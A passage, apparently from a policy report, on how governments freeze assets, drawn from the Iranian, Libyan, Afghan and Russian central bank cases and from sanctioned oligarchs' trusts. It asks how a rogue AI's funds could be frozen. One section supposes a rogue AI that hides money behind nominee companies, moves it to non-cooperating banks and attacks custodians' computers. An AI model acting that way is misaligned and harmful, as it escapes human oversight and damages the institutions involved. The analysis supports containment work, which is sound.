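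The money stayed in New York in the meantime because the Taliban had no accepted way to ask for it. Ostrander (2023), who was the New York Fed's general counsel, describes the rule in *Economic Sanctions and the Law of Central Bank Immunity*. Under American law, the Secretary of State can certify who may control a foreign central bank's property, normally after the ambassador of a recognised government has named that person. No country then recognised the Taliban as Afghanistan's government, so they could not supply a certified signatory.

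The order President Biden eventually issued was mainly meant to protect the money and decide where it should go. Like the American freeze of Kuwait's assets when Iraq invaded in 1990, it kept a country's money from people who had taken the country by force. But families of victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks also had claims. They had won default judgments against the Taliban and were trying to collect them from the central bank's account.

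American law lets such creditors seize only assets that the government has blocked, so a blocking order could have exposed the money to them. OFAC therefore issued a license the same day to transfer $3.5 billion, about half of the total, to help the Afghan people. Ostrander explains that licensed money does not count as blocked for this purpose. That half later went to a new fund in Switzerland. The other half stayed in New York, and in February 2023 a federal court ruled that the creditors could not seize it.

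The case of the Afghan reserves shows that a custodian can stop a payment without a freeze order if it has reason to doubt that the person asking has authority over the account. The New York Fed knew that Kabul had fallen, but a bank that receives a correct password and a routine instruction from software has no similar reason for doubt.

### What took the time

The table includes Russia for comparison. The first two time columns show the time until the legal order, and the third shows the time from the order until the accounts were blocked.

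| Case | Public warning before the order | From the crisis to the order | From the order to the block | Amount | Main custodians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1979 | None known | 10 days from the embassy seizure, about 1 day from the threat to withdraw | No figure | More than $12 billion | American banks and their foreign branches, number unclear |
| Libya, 2011 (United States) | About 1 day | About 10 days from the start of the uprising | Less than 3 days for at least $30 billion | About $38 billion by November | Reportedly one |
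| Afghanistan, 2021–22 | Almost 6 months | Almost 6 months from the Taliban takeover | Money already out of the Taliban's reach | About $7 billion | One, the New York Fed |
| Russia, 2022 | About 1.5 days | 4 days from the invasion | Same day for large holdings | About $300 billion | A few dozen, with perhaps two-thirds at Euroclear |

In the Iranian and Libyan cases, the decision was the slowest step. Ten days passed before each order, while diplomats negotiated, officials worried about Americans in danger and presidents weighed the effects on banks and allies. Putting the decision into law took hours, because the emergency powers act of 1977 let both presidents act with only a declaration and a signature. Banks then took a weekend to find most of the Libyan money.

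A government can decide faster by making most of the decision in advance. American officials had done this with Iran, which let them act about a day after Bani-Sadr's threat. They could not have sped up the banks' search the same way without knowing which names to search for.

### The "without delay" standard

FATF's target is for countries to freeze terrorist assets ideally within hours of a UN listing. For suspects the UN has not listed, the time is counted from when the authorities have reasonable grounds to suspect or believe that someone is a terrorist or finances terrorism.

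Countries often miss the target at the legal stage. Some make a UN listing binding automatically, but others must first pass their own measure. FATF's evaluators repeatedly criticised EU members in the 2010s because days or weeks could pass before a new UN listing took effect in EU law. The same sequence occurred with Libya, although it was not a terrorism case. The EU needed two days to act on the Security Council's decision against Qadhafi, even though the crisis was heavily publicised.

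The standard for suspects who are not on a UN list would be the more useful model for freezing an AI's assets, since it starts from evidence that the authorities have gathered themselves. But "within hours" can mislead, because the period begins only once someone has reasonable grounds for suspicion, which may take months to establish.

### How fast money can leave

An ordinary bank transfer within the EU must reach the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. Large transfers between American banks settle almost immediately, but only while the Federal Reserve's system is open. Both arrangements help the authorities freeze assets. If American officials issue an order on a Friday evening, as they did for Libya, banks have until the system reopens on Sunday night to carry it out.

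Instant payments remove that advantage. In the EU they must arrive within ten seconds, at any time of any day. Banks check their customers against the EU's list of sanctioned people at least once a day and immediately after a new sanction takes effect, but they do not check each instant euro payment because that would slow the system down. In the United States, the largest private instant network has accepted payments of up to $10 million since 2025. The owner of a $10 million account could in principle empty it in seconds on a Saturday night, though many banks set lower limits.

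People can also transfer cryptocurrency at any hour. The Bitcoin network adds a new batch of transactions about every ten minutes, and cautious recipients wait for six batches, or about an hour, before they treat a payment as final. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, adds a batch every twelve seconds. About 61 hours passed between the Libyan order at 8 p.m. on Friday and the start of business on Monday, enough time for Bitcoin to add some 360 batches.

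A freeze can work even if it is as slow as these figures suggest, as long as the owner doesn't know it is coming. An owner who learns of the freeze only when a payment fails is too late to move the money, even if the government spent weeks preparing. A public warning can give the owner time to move it. The advisory on Libya, for example, would have alerted a program that read official websites and could send payments by itself.

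A fast payment helps a sanctioned owner only if the money reaches an institution that will not obey the freeze order, a self-custody wallet, or an account under a name that nobody has connected with the owner. If a sanctioned company sends $10 million from one New York bank to its own account at another, the second bank must freeze it on arrival.

### Famous freezes are the easy ones

These cases are well known because they involved huge sums, and the owners were states with large accounts in their own names. None of the three owners seriously tried to move the money before the authorities could freeze it. Qadhafi's officials did not try to withdraw it as far as the Treasury knew, Bani-Sadr announced his plan to withdraw Iran's money before acting on it, and the Taliban had no recognised signatory. These cases are therefore poor evidence that three days is the normal time for freezing a holding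 whose owner is alert and hidden.

The Iranian money was also unusually exposed. Brookings' *How the Iran hostage crisis shaped the US approach to sanctions* says the new revolutionary government was still working out how to manage its finances abroad and had left large reserves in American banks. It tried to correct this after the sanctions ended. According to the Washington Times column, most Arab governments became reluctant to keep assets within American reach after 1979. Libya had even more reason for caution, since the United States had frozen its assets in 1986, yet by 2011 it again had more than $30 billion within American reach.

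When an owner empties an account before the order arrives, the bank has nothing to block or report, so the failure does not appear in the totals. Better records could show how often this happens, but OFAC did not keep them. Its officials told the Treasury Office of Inspector General that they did not review programmes when they ended, because each was unique and the office lacked the staff to write their histories. In 2004, another US government watchdog had asked for a record of lessons from the recovery of Iraq's assets, after finding little documentation of earlier efforts. The auditors asked OFAC again in 2015 to set up a process for learning from past programmes, and OFAC replied that it had better uses for its limited resources.

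## How do governments keep a joint freeze in place for years?

By November 2026 the allied governments had kept the Russian central bank's reserves frozen for four years and nine months. They imposed the freeze in one weekend, but keeping it in place has required a disputed change in EU law and long litigation in the courts of three countries.

### Who joined, and why so few were enough

The EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland control almost all of the frozen reserves. China, India, Turkey, Brazil and the Gulf states did not join the freeze. This made little difference to money already in Western custody, because China cannot make Euroclear release Russia's assets. Countries outside the freeze could only offer Russia somewhere to keep what it earned afterwards.

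The coalition could be small because the money was in so few places. About €210 billion of it is in the EU, and the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Seven things to know about the EU’s €90bn loan to Ukraine* reports that 86% of that is in Belgium. Belgium, a country of 12 million people, therefore carries most of the risk.

Each government controls only the custodians under its own authority, so a partner that drops out cannot release what the others have frozen. This matters because Washington's position has shifted. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) describes a 28-point American peace plan, allegedly written with a good deal of Russian input. It would have put frozen assets into American-led rebuilding projects in Ukraine, with half the profits going to the United States, and into a joint US–Russian investment fund. More recently, the United States lifted its ban on Russian diesel,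 according to *Compromiso de apoyo a Ucrania y controversia migratoria* (ABC Color, 2026). But dollars made up at most 14% of the frozen money that the New Lines Institute could identify, and most of the rest was in Europe, so Washington could not carry out the peace plan without the Europeans.

### One veto, twice a year

The EU's 2022 ban on transactions with Russia's central bank was a sanction, and all 27 member states had to renew it every six months. If even one had refused, the ban would have lapsed and Euroclear would have had to follow the central bank's next instruction.

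Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, understood the value of a veto over renewals. The European Council on Foreign Relations says that governments friendly to Russia used the renewals to extract concessions from Brussels. The danger of a veto grew in 2025, when the EU began to plan a loan to Ukraine based on the frozen money. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the fear that a veto would force the EU to return the assets to Russia.

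### The December 2025 regulation

On 12 December 2025, the EU governments changed the legal basis of the freeze. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) forbids any direct or indirect transfer of the Russian central bank's assets or reserves. It is based on Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an emergency clause that allows "measures appropriate to the economic situation". These measures need only a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population, so the regulation passed even though Hungary and Slovakia voted against it.

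Before the regulation, the freeze ended unless every member state agreed to continue it, but now it continues until a qualified majority, acting on a proposal from the European Commission, votes to change the regulation. The text sets three conditions for ending the freeze: Russia must stop its war, it must pay Ukraine enough reparations for reconstruction, and its actions must no longer seriously threaten the EU's economy. The Commission has to review the measure by 31 December 2026 and every year after that.

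Holders of the assets, including national central banks, must also tell the Commission what they hold, cryptoassets included, and update the figures every three months. EU officials should therefore now have the count that outside researchers could not make, at least for the European share.

The regulation's weak point is the claim that it is economic policy. The European Commission presented the regulation as a complement to the sanctions, with a separate purpose. The Commission reasoned that Russia would spend any money it got back on the war and on sabotage in Europe, and that both would hurt the EU's economy.

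Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), by the lawyers Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp, rejects this. They note that the ban is almost word for word the one the EU had already adopted as a sanction, and that the treaties forbid using other powers to get round the unanimity rule in foreign policy. The EU's earlier Article 122 measures on the war had expiry dates, while this one has only a review. In a comment below the article, Bruno Striebel replied that the EU's top court has not yet interpreted the relevant treaty article in its current form, and has previously let economic powers serve foreign-policy aims. Leichsenring and Popp answered that a measure's main purpose is what counts. Their argument seems stronger on that point, since hardly anyone in Brussels hid the wish to bypass Hungary. It is less clear whether the judges will undo a freeze of this size for that reason.

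Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta accepted the measure but, Kreilinger reports, stated in the minutes that the decision should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity.

In March 2026 Orbán blocked a new package of sanctions and the payout of an EU loan to Ukraine because oil had stopped flowing through a pipeline to Hungary, according to Topky.sk's *EÚ tlačí na nové sankcie proti Rusku*. Because of the regulation, he could no longer threaten the frozen reserves as well. Orbán, the main holdout, then lost an election. In June all 27 leaders agreed on a text about Ukraine for the first time since December 2024, and also agreed to renew the EU's other economic sanctions on Russia every twelve months instead of every six, as the Slovenian report *Vrh EU po slovesu Orbana znova enoten v podpori Ukrajini* describes. A later election could still bring in another leader who blocks sanctions.

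### Belgium's fear of the bill

The Commission wanted to lend Ukraine up to €165 billion. Euroclear would lend the EU the cash that had built up in its accounts, and the EU would lend it to Ukraine without interest. Ukraine would repay it only if Russia paid reparations. Euroclear would still owe the same sum to the Russian central bank, and would need the money immediately if the freeze ended early or a court ordered it to pay.

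Belgium therefore wanted the other member states to guarantee the loan. Germany was ready to guarantee €50 billion, according to Modern Ghana's *EU Moves to Indefinitely Freeze Russian Assets, Clearing Path for Ukraine Loan*. This did not reassure the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, who said Moscow had made clear that after a confiscation "Belgium and I personally will feel the consequences for eternity".

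The plan to use the frozen money failed at a summit a week after the vote on the freeze. The EU instead borrowed €90 billion on the markets for Ukraine, and Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic stayed out. Governments agreed to hold the money indefinitely but not to use it, because using it would have exposed them to much larger claims.

### Moscow's award against Euroclear

Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow on the day the EU adopted the regulation. The court heard the case behind closed doors, and on 15 May 2026 it awarded the bank 18.2 trillion roubles (about €200 billion), roughly everything Euroclear holds for Russian clients under sanctions. The sum covers the frozen cash, the value of the blocked securities and lost profits, according to the state news agency TASS's *Euroclear refuses to unfreeze Russian Central Bank’s assets*. Euroclear lost its first appeal, and a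 higher Moscow court rejected a further one on 22 October, as Berliner Zeitung's *Streit um 200 Milliarden Euro* (2026) reports.

In a statement that Mediafax (2026) reproduces, Euroclear had already told investors that it would probably lose in Russian courts because Russia does not recognise the sanctions.

The award is of little use to Russia inside the EU. The December regulation forbids courts there to enforce such a judgment and puts the burden of proof on anyone who seeks enforcement. Russia can seize what Euroclear owns in Russia, but it may gain nothing by doing so. The EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, told reporters that a depository can cover such a loss from the blocked assets it holds, according to The Insider's *Russia’s central bank files lawsuit in Luxembourg*. If a Russian court took €1 billion from Euroclear, Euroclear could take the same amount from the central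 bank's frozen money.

The harder problem is that courts in a third country might accept the Moscow judgment. The Moscow court allowed immediate enforcement, which raised concern that Russia would pursue Euroclear's property in other countries outside Europe. In June Euroclear sued Russia's central bank in a Brussels commercial court. According to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026), Euroclear argues that the Moscow trial was "fundamentally unfair", that only Belgian courts have authority over it and that the central bank broke its contract by suing in Russia. The central bank sent lawyers to the first hearing.

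### The cases in Luxembourg

The central bank has also sued in the EU's own courts, asking the General Court in Luxembourg on 27 February 2026 to annul the December regulation. The Austrian Parliament's *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case T-150/26* (2026) lists the action as Central Bank of Russia v. Council. The bank says the regulation denies it access to justice and violates its property rights and its sovereign immunity, the rule that largely protects one state's property from another state's courts. It also argues that the EU needed a unanimous vote, according to Kohanets (2026), in *Russia’s Central Bank Sues EU Court Over Indefinite Freeze of $300B Assets*. Leichsenring and Popp make the same objection, though they think a challenge by an outvoted member state would be more dangerous than one by Russia.

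The bank then brought two more cases. In May it challenged the law behind the €90 billion loan, according to TASS's *Bank of Russia contests regulation of European Parliament, Council in General Court* (2026). In September it challenged an EU rule that lets European courts forbid Russian parties from seeking to enforce certain Russian judgments anywhere in the world, as the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *ЦБ РФ оспорил в суде ЕС механизм блокировки решений российских судов* (2026) reports. That rule is aimed at the third-country problem. In October the General Court let twelve member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief join the case about the reserves, according to РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026).

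### A freeze that pays for itself

In the first nine months of 2026, Euroclear lost €27 million in business because of the sanctions and Russia's countermeasures, and had another €233 million in direct costs, mostly provisions for claims in Russian courts. Over the same period, the blocked Russian assets earned €3.6 billion in interest, almost fourteen times the lost business and direct costs combined, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026). Euroclear has paid about €8 billion of the profits to the EU since July 2024 to support Ukraine, and keeps the rest as a buffer against future losses.

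Russia's frozen reserves turned into cash that a depository could invest, so the freeze produced income for the people who maintained it. Few other targets would be so convenient. Frozen bitcoin earns no interest, and a frozen company may need money to keep operating.

### The debate of late 2026

The idea of using the assets themselves returned in August 2026, when several EU foreign ministers wrote a letter supporting it but accepted that no member state should bear undue financial risk (Blackburn, 2026, *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure*). In October President Zelensky asked for another €70 billion for 2027, and EU leaders asked for a study of ways to pay, including the frozen assets (Fakti.bg, *EU ends Brussels summit without budget deal*). Senior officials told The Kyiv Independent that the assets would be at the bottom of the list of options.

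On 18 November the Commission proposed a further €45 billion loan instead. The same day the EU's ambassador to Ukraine, Katarína Mathernová, told a conference in Kyiv that bringing the assets into the talks on the EU's next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). A week later 24 member states backed the loan, though Bulgaria supported only the non-military part, and leaders postponed the decision until December, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *24 країни ЄС підтримали пропозицію щодо додаткового кредиту Україні на EUR45 млрд*.

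The EU has still kept a claim on the money. Dombrovskis said in November that it would stay frozen until Russia paid reparations, and that the EU reserved the right to use it to repay the €90 billion loan if Russia refused (Fakti.bg's *The EU Will Keep Russian Assets Frozen Until Moscow Pays Reparations* quotes him). The Commission also expects income from the assets to repay other loans to Ukraine. Report.az's *EU Commission plans to keep Russian assets frozen* (2026), which relies on Russian media, concludes that the freeze will last at least 35 years. That figure seems to come from dividing about €140 billion in repayments by €4 billion a year, not from a plan, and the regulation would require the EU to end the freeze sooner if Russia met the three conditions. But releasing the assets will cost the EU more as more loans depend on the income.

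### Do freezes drive reserves away?

In February 2022, Janet Yellen worried that other countries would stop keeping reserves where the West could block them, and European officials have repeated that concern ever since. The European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund both warned that using the Russian money would harm the euro's reputation, according to torre.news' *EU bypasses vetoes to freeze Russian assets indefinitely*. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, told EU leaders in October 2025 that any use of the assets had to respect international law and protect financial stability, according to a second-hand account in Newsbomb's *Η ΕΕ μεταθέτει για τον Δεκέμβριο τη συμφωνία*.

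The caution of Arab governments after 1979 and Russia's move out of dollars partly support this worry. But leaving is hard, as Russia found when it lost its euros too, and as Libya's return to American banks suggests. The currencies a central bank can use in a crisis mostly belong to the countries that joined the freeze.

If the freeze had scared customers away, Euroclear should have been the first to suffer, but it reported record business income in October 2026. This is weaker evidence about how governments reacted, because most of Euroclear's customers are private banks and investors, who have less reason to fear sanctions.

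The two institutions were warning about the use of the money, which had already been frozen for years. A government that fears a Western freeze has had reason to move its money out of the West since 2022, so confiscation would do extra harm only by driving away governments that can accept losing access to their money but not ownership of it. The December regulation weakens this distinction, because Russia now gets its money back only if it pays reparations that may exceed the whole sum.

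### If the target were an AI

No coalition has ever frozen an AI system's money, so this paragraph reasons from the Russian case. Freezing an AI's money would avoid some of the legal and financial problems of that freeze. An AI could not claim sovereign immunity unless its money was in the name of a state or a state-owned company. It would have no courts of its own to award damages against a custodian, so no country would need the guarantees that Belgium demanded. The people and companies named on the accounts could still sue in ordinary courts for ordinary sums. An AI might retaliate in other ways, for example by attacking a custodian's computers.

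An AI also has no seat on the UN Security Council. Russia could veto any UN freeze of its reserves, so the coalition had to act without the UN. In the Libyan case the Council ordered a freeze within days, and such an order binds every UN member, including governments that would never join Western sanctions. The Council could order a freeze of a rogue AI's assets if no permanent member had a reason to protect the AI.

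A state might well have a reason not to cooperate with a freeze. It might be using the AI for research or espionage, or earning money from companies the AI runs, and it might believe it could keep the AI under control. A single holdout would also matter more than it did in 2022. Unlike Russia's central bank, an AI with $10 million could use a bank almost anywhere, including one in a country unlikely to cooperate.

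Governments may also doubt the evidence. Nobody disputed that Russia's central bank owned the reserves frozen in 2022, but the proof that an AI controls a company in Dubai might be a developer's internal records or intelligence that a government would not want to share. If the United States asked China to freeze a Chinese firm's accounts on such evidence, China could reasonably suspect an attack on a competitor, and the United States would suspect the same if China asked it to freeze an American firm's accounts.

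It is also unclear how a freeze on a rogue AI's assets would end. Russia can in principle meet the EU's three conditions, and a peace negotiator can offer it the money. Governments would have no such deal to make with a rogue AI, so they would be less tempted to lift the freeze in exchange for concessions. But they would still have to decide who gets the money after someone shut the AI down.

The United States and China, the two countries that would matter most, have only begun to talk. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government is known to have promised to trace or freeze money under these arrangements. If the United States asked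 China to block an account in Shanghai, the outcome would still depend on whether Beijing believed the evidence.

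## How much do named people and companies keep out of reach?

The Russian central bank had accounts in its own name, while the people and companies sanctioned over the war often hold property through trusts, relatives and chains of companies. After governments publish the names, banks and investigators have to work out what each target owns.

### What governments have frozen

In March 2022 the G7 countries, Australia and the EU set up the Russian Elites, Proxies, and Oligarchs (REPO) Task Force. Its members blocked more than $30 billion in the first 100 days, according to the *Russian Elites, Proxies, and Oligarchs Task Force Joint Statement* (REPO Task Force, 2022), and more than $58 billion by March 2023 (REPO Task Force, 2023). No later joint total or current total for the United States alone seems to be public.

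The table gives the latest figures from the other main authorities. The EU figures come from the European Commission's *Sanctions against individuals, companies and organisations*, the British figures from OFSI, and the Swiss figures from Report's *Switzerland's frozen Russian asset haul climbs above $10B* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. None of these figures is meant to include the central bank's reserves.

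| Authority | Assets frozen | Date | People and entities listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than €28 billion | April 2026 | Over 2,700 |
| Britain, annual review | £22.5 billion | 2024 | 2,113 |
| Britain, running total since February 2022 | £28.7 billion | May 2025 | 2,113 |
| Switzerland | 8.5 billion francs | November 2026 | About 2,790 |

At $1.15 to the euro and $1.30 to the pound, these total between $72 billion and $80 billion, depending on which British figure we use. The sum is rough because the dates differ and the British figures include some assets held abroad, which another country may also have counted.

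Britain's two figures differ because holders report current values for the annual review, while the running total records each asset at its value on the day of the freeze. A year earlier, the two methods gave £10.2 billion and £25 billion. OFSI says neither gives a complete picture.

The Swiss total has also moved for reasons unrelated to new sanctions. It fell from 7.5 billion francs in late 2022 to 5.8 billion at the end of 2023 because frozen securities lost value, according to SECO's *Ukraine* (2024), a notice from the Swiss economics ministry's State Secretariat for Economic Affairs. By March 2025, three years after the freeze began, it had risen to 7.4 billion. TASS's *Russian assets blocked in Switzerland reach $8.4 bln* reports that 1.7 billion of this, almost a quarter, came from one completed investigation, whose contents the Swiss did not disclose. Higher prices and new listings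 added 450 million, while approved releases and other reductions removed 510 million.

The total value of Russian assets frozen in Germany fell from almost €4.4 billion in 2023 to about €2.9 billion in 2025, according to osna.fm's *Germany Cuts Russian Asset Freezes, Sparking Concerns About Sanctions Effectiveness*. The fall could reflect lower asset prices, licensed payments or removals from the sanctions list, so it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone evaded the freeze.

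### How much wealth is there to freeze?

The economists Filip Novokmet, Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman made the best-known estimate of Russian private wealth abroad. They put the offshore wealth of rich Russians in 2015 at about 75% of Russia's national income, or somewhat under $1 trillion. All Russian households together held roughly the same amount in financial assets at home.

The economists inferred offshore wealth from a gap in official statistics. Russia had exported far more than it imported for over two decades, which should have left Russians with large holdings abroad, but the statistics showed only a small part of them. The estimate therefore depends on the accuracy of the trade figures and on assumptions about how much of the missing money its owners spent, lost or invested well. It is also more than ten years old.

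If the true figure was $900 billion, governments have frozen between 6% and 9% of it. But most rich Russians are not on any sanctions list, and banks have no duty to freeze their money. To know how much the listed people have kept out of reach, we would need a reliable estimate of what they own abroad, and none seems to exist.

The share of Russian assets that Switzerland froze depends on which total is used. Swiss banks held at least 150 billion francs of Russian assets in 2022, according to the Swiss Bankers Association, as reported by RBC-Ukraine (2026). Under a separate reporting duty, described in SECO's *Ukraine* (2022), banks reported 46.1 billion francs in deposits belonging to Russian nationals and to people and companies in Russia. By November 2022, Switzerland had frozen 7.5 billion francs, equal to 5% of the 150 billion and 16% of the 46.1 billion. The owners of the reported deposits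 were mostly people whom Switzerland had not sanctioned. Concealment cannot explain why most of these deposits stayed unfrozen, because banks had already identified them as Russian and reported them to the government.

### When does a company belong to a listed person?

A listed person's bank account is easy to recognise, but much private wealth is held in companies with several owners. The United States freezes a company's assets if listed owners together hold at least 50% of it.

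Suppose a company is worth $200 million. A listed businessman owns 49% of it, and an unsanctioned partner owns the rest. American banks must block the businessman's shares, worth $98 million, and any dividends due to him. But the company can keep using its bank accounts, borrowing and trading. If a second listed person bought 1% of the company from the partner, the listed owners would together hold 50%, and banks would have to block all of the company's property.

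The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If the businessman owns half of a holding company that owns half of a factory, the holding company and the factory are both blocked, even though his economic share of the factory is only a quarter.

The EU and Britain also look at control. In March 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian case in which two banks had frozen the assets of EM System. The company was not on any sanctions list, but a Belarusian listed since 2020 held 50% of it, according to Agence Europe's *Assets of a company not sanctioned by EU can be frozen*. The court ruled that a 50% holding creates a presumption of control that the company can rebut, as Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board explains in *Assets of non-listed companies may be frozen if controlled by sanctioned persons*. Member states must give both the company and the listed person a way to challenge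 the freeze.

A 49% stake would be too small to trigger that presumption for the businessman in the example. A European authority could still freeze the company if it proved that he controlled it, for instance by showing that his partner always voted as he wished. The British test of control could also cover that arrangement. Comparing the three systems, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs thinks the EU test is probably the most demanding for trusts. It adds that American officials also look at who really holds power over a trust, but start from ownership.

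Under the US rule, a bank that knows who a company's shareholders are can work out whether sanctions cover the company by adding up shareholdings. A control test also covers arrangements that this method misses, but it requires evidence about how people behave. It can also lead nervous banks to refuse customers who have no link to a listed person.

Courts disagree about how much evidence is enough to prove control. In *Mints v. PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023), England's Court of Appeal took the view that political authority over a state-linked Russian bank could amount to control. In September 2026, the EU's court rejected similar reasoning in a case about an energy company. It held that authorities need concrete and objective evidence that a listed person actually controls the company, and that pointing to Russia's authoritarian system of government is not enough, according to *Svårare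 att frysa ryska tillgångar* (Stenlund, 2026).

### A trust changed three weeks before the listing

In a trust, one person, the settlor, hands property to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner and manages it for a beneficiary. A wealthy person can therefore benefit from a company without being listed as a shareholder.

Squire Patton Boggs describes a case involving four Italian companies with a Bermudan parent, whose shares were held in a trust run by a professional trustee in Switzerland. On 7 February 2022, seventeen days before Russia invaded Ukraine, a new deed excluded the man who had set up the trust from any future benefit. The EU put him on its sanctions list on 28 February, and on 16 March the Italian authorities froze the companies anyway, because they regarded them as still his in substance.

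The trustee and the companies went to a court in Rome, which asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law meant by assets "belonging to" or "controlled by" a listed person. The Court of Justice answered on 21 May 2026, more than four years after the freeze. According to its press release, *Restrictive measures* (2026), which gives no names or sums, the freeze covers trust assets if the settlor can still use them, benefit from them, dispose of them or influence the trustee, even if he has no legal link to the assets.

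The court also said that judges may consider as evidence whether the settlor holds most of the trustee's shares, and his relationship with the directors of the frozen companies. They may also consider whether a company was set up or changed its identity shortly before the sanctions, and whether the structure is needlessly complicated. The court left it to the Italian court to decide whether this settlor had kept any power.

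On the same day, the court decided two cases about beneficiaries. In one, a man's wife had replaced him as beneficiary of a Bermuda trust that indirectly held an Italian company. Squire Patton Boggs says this happened shortly after he was sanctioned, and the EU sanctioned her too in 2022. The other case concerned a yacht held through a trust whose only beneficiary was the same woman. Both trusts barred sanctioned people from using the assets, but the court held that this did not protect the assets if she had real power over them. The court did not presume that every transfer to a relative is evasion.

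These answers are effectively binding on courts throughout the EU, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Ownership and Control Criteria* (2026). Even under a broad rule, though, the authorities must prove the facts. Less than six weeks later, a Frankfurt court ruled that EU sanctions no longer applied to the *Dilbar*, a superyacht that media reports had linked to the Russian billionaire Alisher Usmanov. The authorities had not shown that he had any connection to, or influence over, the trust that owned it, according to The Moscow Times' *German Court Rules EU Sanctions No Longer Apply to Superyacht* (2026). The ruling could still be appealed. The US Treasury valued the yacht at between $600 million and $735 million in March 2022.

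A large trust can go unnoticed for years. The United States sanctioned the Russian businessman Suleiman Kerimov in April 2018. In June 2022 the Treasury blocked the Heritage Trust, based in Delaware, which it said held more than $1 billion in which he had an interest. According to the Treasury, the trust was formed in July 2017, nine months before he was sanctioned, and had invested in large American companies through layers of shell companies. The money was in the United States throughout, and every bank there was already required to freeze his property, but the authorities took four years to connect it to him.

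The paperwork in these cases hid or changed a person's link to the property, but the property stayed within the authorities' reach, so they could freeze it once they had evidence of the link. Assets that owners moved to countries outside the coalition do not appear in these cases, because European and American authorities could not freeze them. The known cases therefore probably make concealment look less successful than it is.

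### What beneficial ownership registers add

A register of beneficial owners is an official database of the people who own or control companies, usually including anyone who holds more than about 25% of one. An investigator can search it by name instead of asking each bank about its customers. It would show the businessman with 49% of a company, even though his stake is too small to block the company under the US rule. EU rules also count the settlor of a trust as one of its beneficial owners, so a settlor who gives up all benefit from the trust should still appear.

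Registers are only as accurate as the information that companies file. An owner can hide behind a relative's name in a register as well as at a bank, and a company run by software would still name a human being in its entry. A trust in Bermuda may not have to register in the EU unless it does certain kinds of business there. But even a false entry can help investigators, who can compare it with tax records, bank files and leaks.

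The EU had required member states to open their company registers to the public. On 22 November 2022 the Court of Justice struck down that requirement in a case from Luxembourg, because it intruded too far on owners' privacy and the protection of their personal data. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their public registers within days. Governments and banks kept their access. The court accepted that journalists and anti-corruption groups could have a legitimate interest in the data, but they now had to apply for access and could no longer search freely for names that officials had missed.

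The EU has kept the registers themselves. In May 2026, on the same day as its trust judgments, the court found Italy's rules compatible in principle with EU law, according to LCA's *Italy's Beneficial Ownership Register* (2026). Those rules cover Italian fiduciary mandates, which resemble trusts because another party holds assets for a client.

The United States introduced and then largely dropped a requirement that companies report their owners. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies had to report their owners to FinCEN, which expected about 32 million of them to file in the first year. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, but they did not have to name their American owners. The public had never had access to the database, so the change took information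 away from the authorities. A Delaware shell company no longer has to tell FinCEN who owns it, though a bank may still ask when the company opens an account.

### Why a central bank is easier

The allies froze about 48% of the Russian central bank's reserves. No comparable percentage exists for listed people and companies, because nobody knows their total wealth. But the central bank's frozen assets in the EU were worth about seven times as much as those of all the listed people and companies together, according to figures the EU's financial services commissioner gave in 2025, reported by Eunews.

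Much of the gap between frozen private assets and total Russian wealth abroad exists because governments have chosen to sanction only some of the owners, as the Swiss deposits show. Governments could freeze more by sanctioning more people, without finding any hidden accounts. But they would need evidence against each person, and most rich Russians may have done nothing that justifies sanctions.

Much of the difference in speed comes from how concentrated the assets are. The EU's €28 billion averages about €10 million per listed person or entity, and Britain's annual figure averages about £11 million. A few very rich people probably hold most of the money, but authorities still have to repeat the search for more than 2,000 names, checking relatives and companies each time, and each name can lead to a separate court case.

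Warning time matters less than one might expect, because the central bank also had years to prepare. But it needed reserves it could sell in a crisis, while a private owner without that need can more easily move money into property in Dubai or give shares to a relative. People left off the first lists also had longer to prepare than the central bank, because the EU kept adding names in new packages, the twentieth of which came by 2026.

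The wealth that listed people have concealed is the hardest part to measure. The billion dollars in the Heritage Trust and the 1.7 billion francs from the Swiss investigation give some idea of how much banks can miss at first. Swiss authorities had received more than 870 reports of suspected evasion by November 2026, up from 600 a year and a half earlier. These reports are only suspicions, though, and the rise may partly reflect better reporting.

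Sanctioned customers can sometimes spend money even when their bank has the right name and the right account. In September 2025 OFSI published a notice against the British bank Vanquis, which had failed to restrict a sanctioned customer's account for eight days. During that time, the customer withdrew cash and made a purchase.

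## What can governments freeze when they do not know the owner?

Sanctions officials start with a name and look for the property. Police who pursue the profits of drug trafficking or fraud often have to find both the owner and the money, and they recover very little of the money. A government can also temporarily freeze everyone's accounts without searching for the owner. Several governments have done this in banking crises, and it seriously harmed people who had done nothing wrong.

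### How much criminal money do the authorities freeze?

Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016), a survey by the EU's police agency, estimates that between 2010 and 2014 the authorities froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds in the EU and confiscated 1.1%.

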